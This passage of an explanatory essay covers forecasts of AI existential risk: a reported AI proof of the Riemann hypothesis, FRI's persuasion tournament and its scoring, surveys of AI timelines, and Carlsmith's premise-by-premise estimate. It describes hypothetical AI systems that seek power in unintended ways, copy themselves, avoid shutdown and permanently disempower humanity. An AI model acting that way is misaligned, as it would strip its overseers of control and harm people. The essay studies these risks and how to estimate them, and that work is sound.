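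Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the trends will continue, and a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone if they do. The chance that both happen is 5%. If a good grade for 2025 raises the first probability to 80%, the chance of both rises to 8%. The 10% stays the same because the grade doesn't measure anything about the AI's goals.

### Was the Riemann hypothesis named in advance?

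After Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that it was "the singular math result that had been named, in advance" as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of the statement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, including Yudkowsky's claim that people had been naming the result for three decades.

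People had connected the hypothesis with dangerous AI before. Understanding AI notes that in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. But he was illustrating how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster, not claiming that an AI able to find a proof must be dangerous.

In December 2024, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He said they would predictably get that news later, unless they died first, so they might as well feel that way now. He was predicting, almost two years ahead, that AI would find a proof, but he gave no date and didn't say what the proof would reveal about the AI. Neither text shows that people had singled out this result as a warning sign. Somebody may have done so elsewhere, but confirming that would require a dated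 quotation.

Yudkowsky's November 2026 post makes an argument that the 2024 post does not. He wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. *Understanding AI* suggests that such skill may be too narrow to help with tasks like planning a wedding. That would not refute Yudkowsky, since nobody has a definite test for a good wedding plan. His argument would lose support if models became much better at proving theorems but no better at speeding up AI research.

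The date of the proof is more informative than its existence, since people with different views of the danger could have expected AI to find one eventually. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was 2035. Matt Schwartz had bet in December 2024 that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200 at even odds from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Unlike Yudkowsky's warning sign, their bet had a deadline and a clear winner.

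The best guess at the date shows that one correct prediction is little reason to trust the next. On 20 July 2026, someone who posts as Myk described the Riemann hypothesis being proved on 21 November, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. In the same post, a model claims in January 2027 to have proved that P equals NP, in February someone dismisses the halting problem as a confusion, and two days later Gödel's work is overturned. Getting the date right gives us no reason to doubt Turing's theorem, which doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves.

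Christiano and Yudkowsky could now bet on something closer to their real disagreement. In 2021 Christiano said that AI would at some point double the whole field's rate of progress, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, is close to the first doubling, though it covers only one company. A bet on the next doubling would test the feedback that Christiano expects to drive later doublings, but it would distinguish between the two theories only if Yudkowsky first said which results his theory rules out.

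## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: putting probabilities on untested claims

Christiano and Yudkowsky put probabilities on an event less than four years away, and could then find out whose number was better. A probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is harder to score, because the answer is decades away and nobody would be alive to score it if extinction happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, asked 169 people for such probabilities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-term forecasters tended to hold any particular view of the long-term risks.

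### Who took part and what they said

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two. The other 89 were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

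The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
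| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Many of the sceptics doubted that anyone would build sufficiently advanced AI in time. Others pointed out how hard it would be to kill everybody. One team noted that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. The difficulty of killing everybody is a reason to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why the groups' estimates for catastrophe also differ nearly sixfold.

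Different expectations about timing explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure was still six times as high.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge. They did not converge. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if people were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if they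 were looking for support for what they already believed and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

The format may also have been at fault. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. He said he often waited more than a week for a teammate's reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

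There are two further reasons not to read the medians as the considered opinion of experts in general. First, about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Second, people's estimates of low probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of human extinction at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. FRI did not test whether the same change would affect experts or superforecasters. It would probably affect them less, but even a hundredth of that 750,000-fold difference would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

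### Paying people to predict each other

A prize for accuracy gives forecasters a reason to think hard when the outcome will soon be known, as with tomorrow's weather. For dates after 2030, FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the year before in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In its original form, organisers divide accomplished forecasters into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. The idea is that if you expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

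Karger and colleagues use a three-player game to show what can go wrong. The players estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone says 0, nobody gains by switching alone, so that answer is stable. The other two answers are stable for the same reason. Only 500 million remains stable if the players know that at least one of them always does the careful modelling and expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number.

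The second condition is hard to meet in a dispute about superintelligence, where careful people reach very different numbers. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't reward a forecaster for being right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose the real risk is 10%, almost everyone believes it is 1%, and one forecaster has found the mistake. She wins the most by predicting that the others will say 1%. Participants in the tournament also gave their own forecasts, so she could record her 10%, but the prize was for predicting other people's forecasts.

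Some evidence suggests that reciprocal scoring works on questions whose answers can be checked. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against outcomes, or a control group with neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. This shows that predicting one's peers can motivate people about as well as predicting events. But the answers to those questions soon became known, and forecasters had long experience with similar ones. Such an experiment would not reveal a mistake that everyone shares about an unprecedented event.

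In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Those lower estimates are not necessarily better, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues also found in 2025 that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried others were, but this shows only that they misjudged other people's opinions, not that they misjudged AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called such measures a "silver standard", to treat warily unless they also help to predict real outcomes.

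### The first real outcomes

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest that Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level by then, and experts 8.6%.

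The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate such forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Since AI reached gold, the superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1.

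FRI also reported the probability each group had given to the results that language models later achieved on the MMLU exams, the QuALITY reading test and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are as follows.

| Outcome | Superforecasters: probability | Brier score | Experts: probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
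| MATH result | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Both groups underestimated AI all four times, the superforecasters by more. The errors are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee the general improvement in language models would have made all four.

The superforecasters' caution served them better on the cost of hydrogen. They expected a kilogram made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both clearly outperformed educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts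 was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

FRI had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts were more credible, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Neither side can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with it. This result could still change, because 38 questions are few and most were not about AI.

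More answers are due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question leaves the definition of AGI to one philosopher's judgement, but it will be easy to check whether he has said so.

The extinction forecasts will remain almost impossible to compare for accuracy. If humanity is still here in 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% will get a Brier score of 0.00001 and the experts' 3% will get 0.0009, both excellent. The likelihood ratio will be 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 in the superforecasters' favour. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would be about 51% confident in the superforecasters after 78 years.

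### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the results of this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a study that might settle the matter.

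Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after GPT-4.

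The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments did, and the concerned group said they would be less worried if years passed without one. On average, the answer would reduce the disagreement between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

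A person who follows Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have changed it already. FRI gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, these estimates still average 1%. Even after a yes, she would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

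The gap shrinks on average only if the two sides also expect different answers to the question, and they mostly didn't. The tournament had already found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same trouble finding something to bet on. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and collected 75. A better list may help, but the two sides would probably have noticed by now if one answer could settle most of the dispute.

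The sceptics were less dismissive of AI than their 0.12% suggests. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with the concerned group's 88%. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or a halving of the population, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

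The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had driven many large animals to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. A long enough record of predictions based on such arguments might settle how far to trust them, but no single observation by 2030 is likely to. Koçak and colleagues point out that moral disagreement played little part here or among the podcast guests they studied.

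### When will it arrive?

People have been guessing the date of human-level AI for longer than they have been guessing its risks, so their record on dates is easier to check. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined that record in *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions*, using 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed closely resembled the ones still open.

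One case that Armstrong and colleagues examine is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers knew as much about the subject as anyone, and thought that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues argue that expertise is most reliable where people get quick and frequent feedback, and nobody gets that when predicting the arrival of human-level AI. They recommend relying more on explicit models than on experts' impressions, and being much less certain in general.

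Participants in FRI's tournament had that record of hype to learn from, but they still expected too little progress over the next three years. The record supports wide uncertainty, which allows for an early arrival as well as a late one, though some people use it to dismiss short timelines.

Larger surveys don't remove the problem. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the answers can't reasonably be 69 years apart. At least one of them must be wrong, as with the contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found in GPT-4's forecasts.

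*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest forecasts from the panel that FRI now surveys regularly. For the forecast event to count, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it has. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming that it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Quoting 2050 without that condition overstates the experts' confidence, because an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, half of it before 2050, gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

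In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did, but they now give a slightly earlier date. The questions and participants were different in 2022, so this may not be a real change of mind. Based on recent benchmark results, FRI thinks the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

### Multiplying the premises

A philosopher can also divide the claim into steps, put a probability on each and multiply, instead of asking many people for one number. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) does this for AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help them. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, and all the premises concern the period up to 2070. The other two columns show the results if every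 estimate moves by ten percentage points (the last can rise only to 100%).

| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 30% | 40% | 50% |
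| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could confidently say that one of these premises is 40% likely rather than 30% or 50%. Yet the highest total is about eight times the lowest, roughly the same ratio as between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the tournament. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. When reviewers put their own probabilities into his argument, Thorstad got a tiny fraction of 1% and Soares got over 75%.

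The method helps people find where they disagree. Two people who give totals of 1% and 30% may find that they agree on five premises and differ only on whether people could stop a power-seeking system before it took control. They can then look for evidence on that question, even if they can't test the total.

The total also covers only one kind of disaster. It leaves out terrorists who use AI to make a pandemic, people who gradually hand over their decisions to machines that never seize power, and everything after 2070. Someone who quotes 5% as the overall risk from AI assumes that every other route has zero probability, which Carlsmith didn't claim.

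Multiplying probabilities can also mislead people when the premises depend on each other. Suppose you think two theories of AI are equally likely. Under one, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, and under the other, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each premise looks 50% likely, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. But if the first theory is right, all six premises are true with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Since that theory has a 50% chance of being right, the correct total is about 27%, seventeen times as high.

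The error comes from using 50% for every premise. If the first premise turns out to be true, that is evidence for the first theory, and the second premise becomes 82% likely. Carlsmith avoids the error in principle, because he asks how likely each premise is given the earlier ones. In practice, it is hard to imagine that four surprising things have already happened and then guess the probability of a fifth without bias. Yudkowsky calls the resulting underestimate the "multiple-stage fallacy". He has a point, but a critic could say his own argument has the reverse problem, since someone who finds a story compelling may rate every step as nearly certain.

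### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should not rely on these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from known laws, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path, but nobody has comparable laws for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't show good judgement on rare or unprecedented ones.

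The arithmetic supports them on this last point. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, when the real chance of each is 0.01%. Most likely, none of them happens. But there would have been a 37% chance of that even if 1% had been right, so her record looks respectable although she overestimated every risk a hundredfold. Detecting her error would take several hundred such questions, and forecasters who did well on them might still do badly on AI.

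One reply is that governments can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. A minister who decides against a safety law because the danger is "speculative" has treated the probability as low, and nobody can check or criticise a number he never states. Alexander makes a related argument in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), pointing out that people give well-calibrated probabilities for one-off events such as elections, which also lack a long series of identical cases. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such probabilities are meaningless, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts, because good calibration on elections may not carry over to them.

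Some decisions don't depend on which number is right. One of the sceptics in FRI's collaboration wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Suppose a measure would prevent a tenth of the risk of extinction. It would lower the risk by 0.3 percentage points if the experts' 3% is right, and by about 0.04 if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right. An outside audit of a few companies may well be worthwhile on either figure. Whether a worldwide ban on training larger models is worthwhile may depend on who is right, and the tournament gives a government no good way to find out.

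Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the true figure could be far below both, and that a state needs more than a guess to justify restricting what people may do. They prefer measures that would be useful whatever the probability of extinction, such as better defences against cyberattacks. Governments already receive FRI's forecasts for other purposes. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on FRI's research to give policymakers more specific scenarios. A forecast of what AI will be able to do by 2030 is much easier to defend than one of extinction by 2100, because people can check it in 2030 and score the forecasters.
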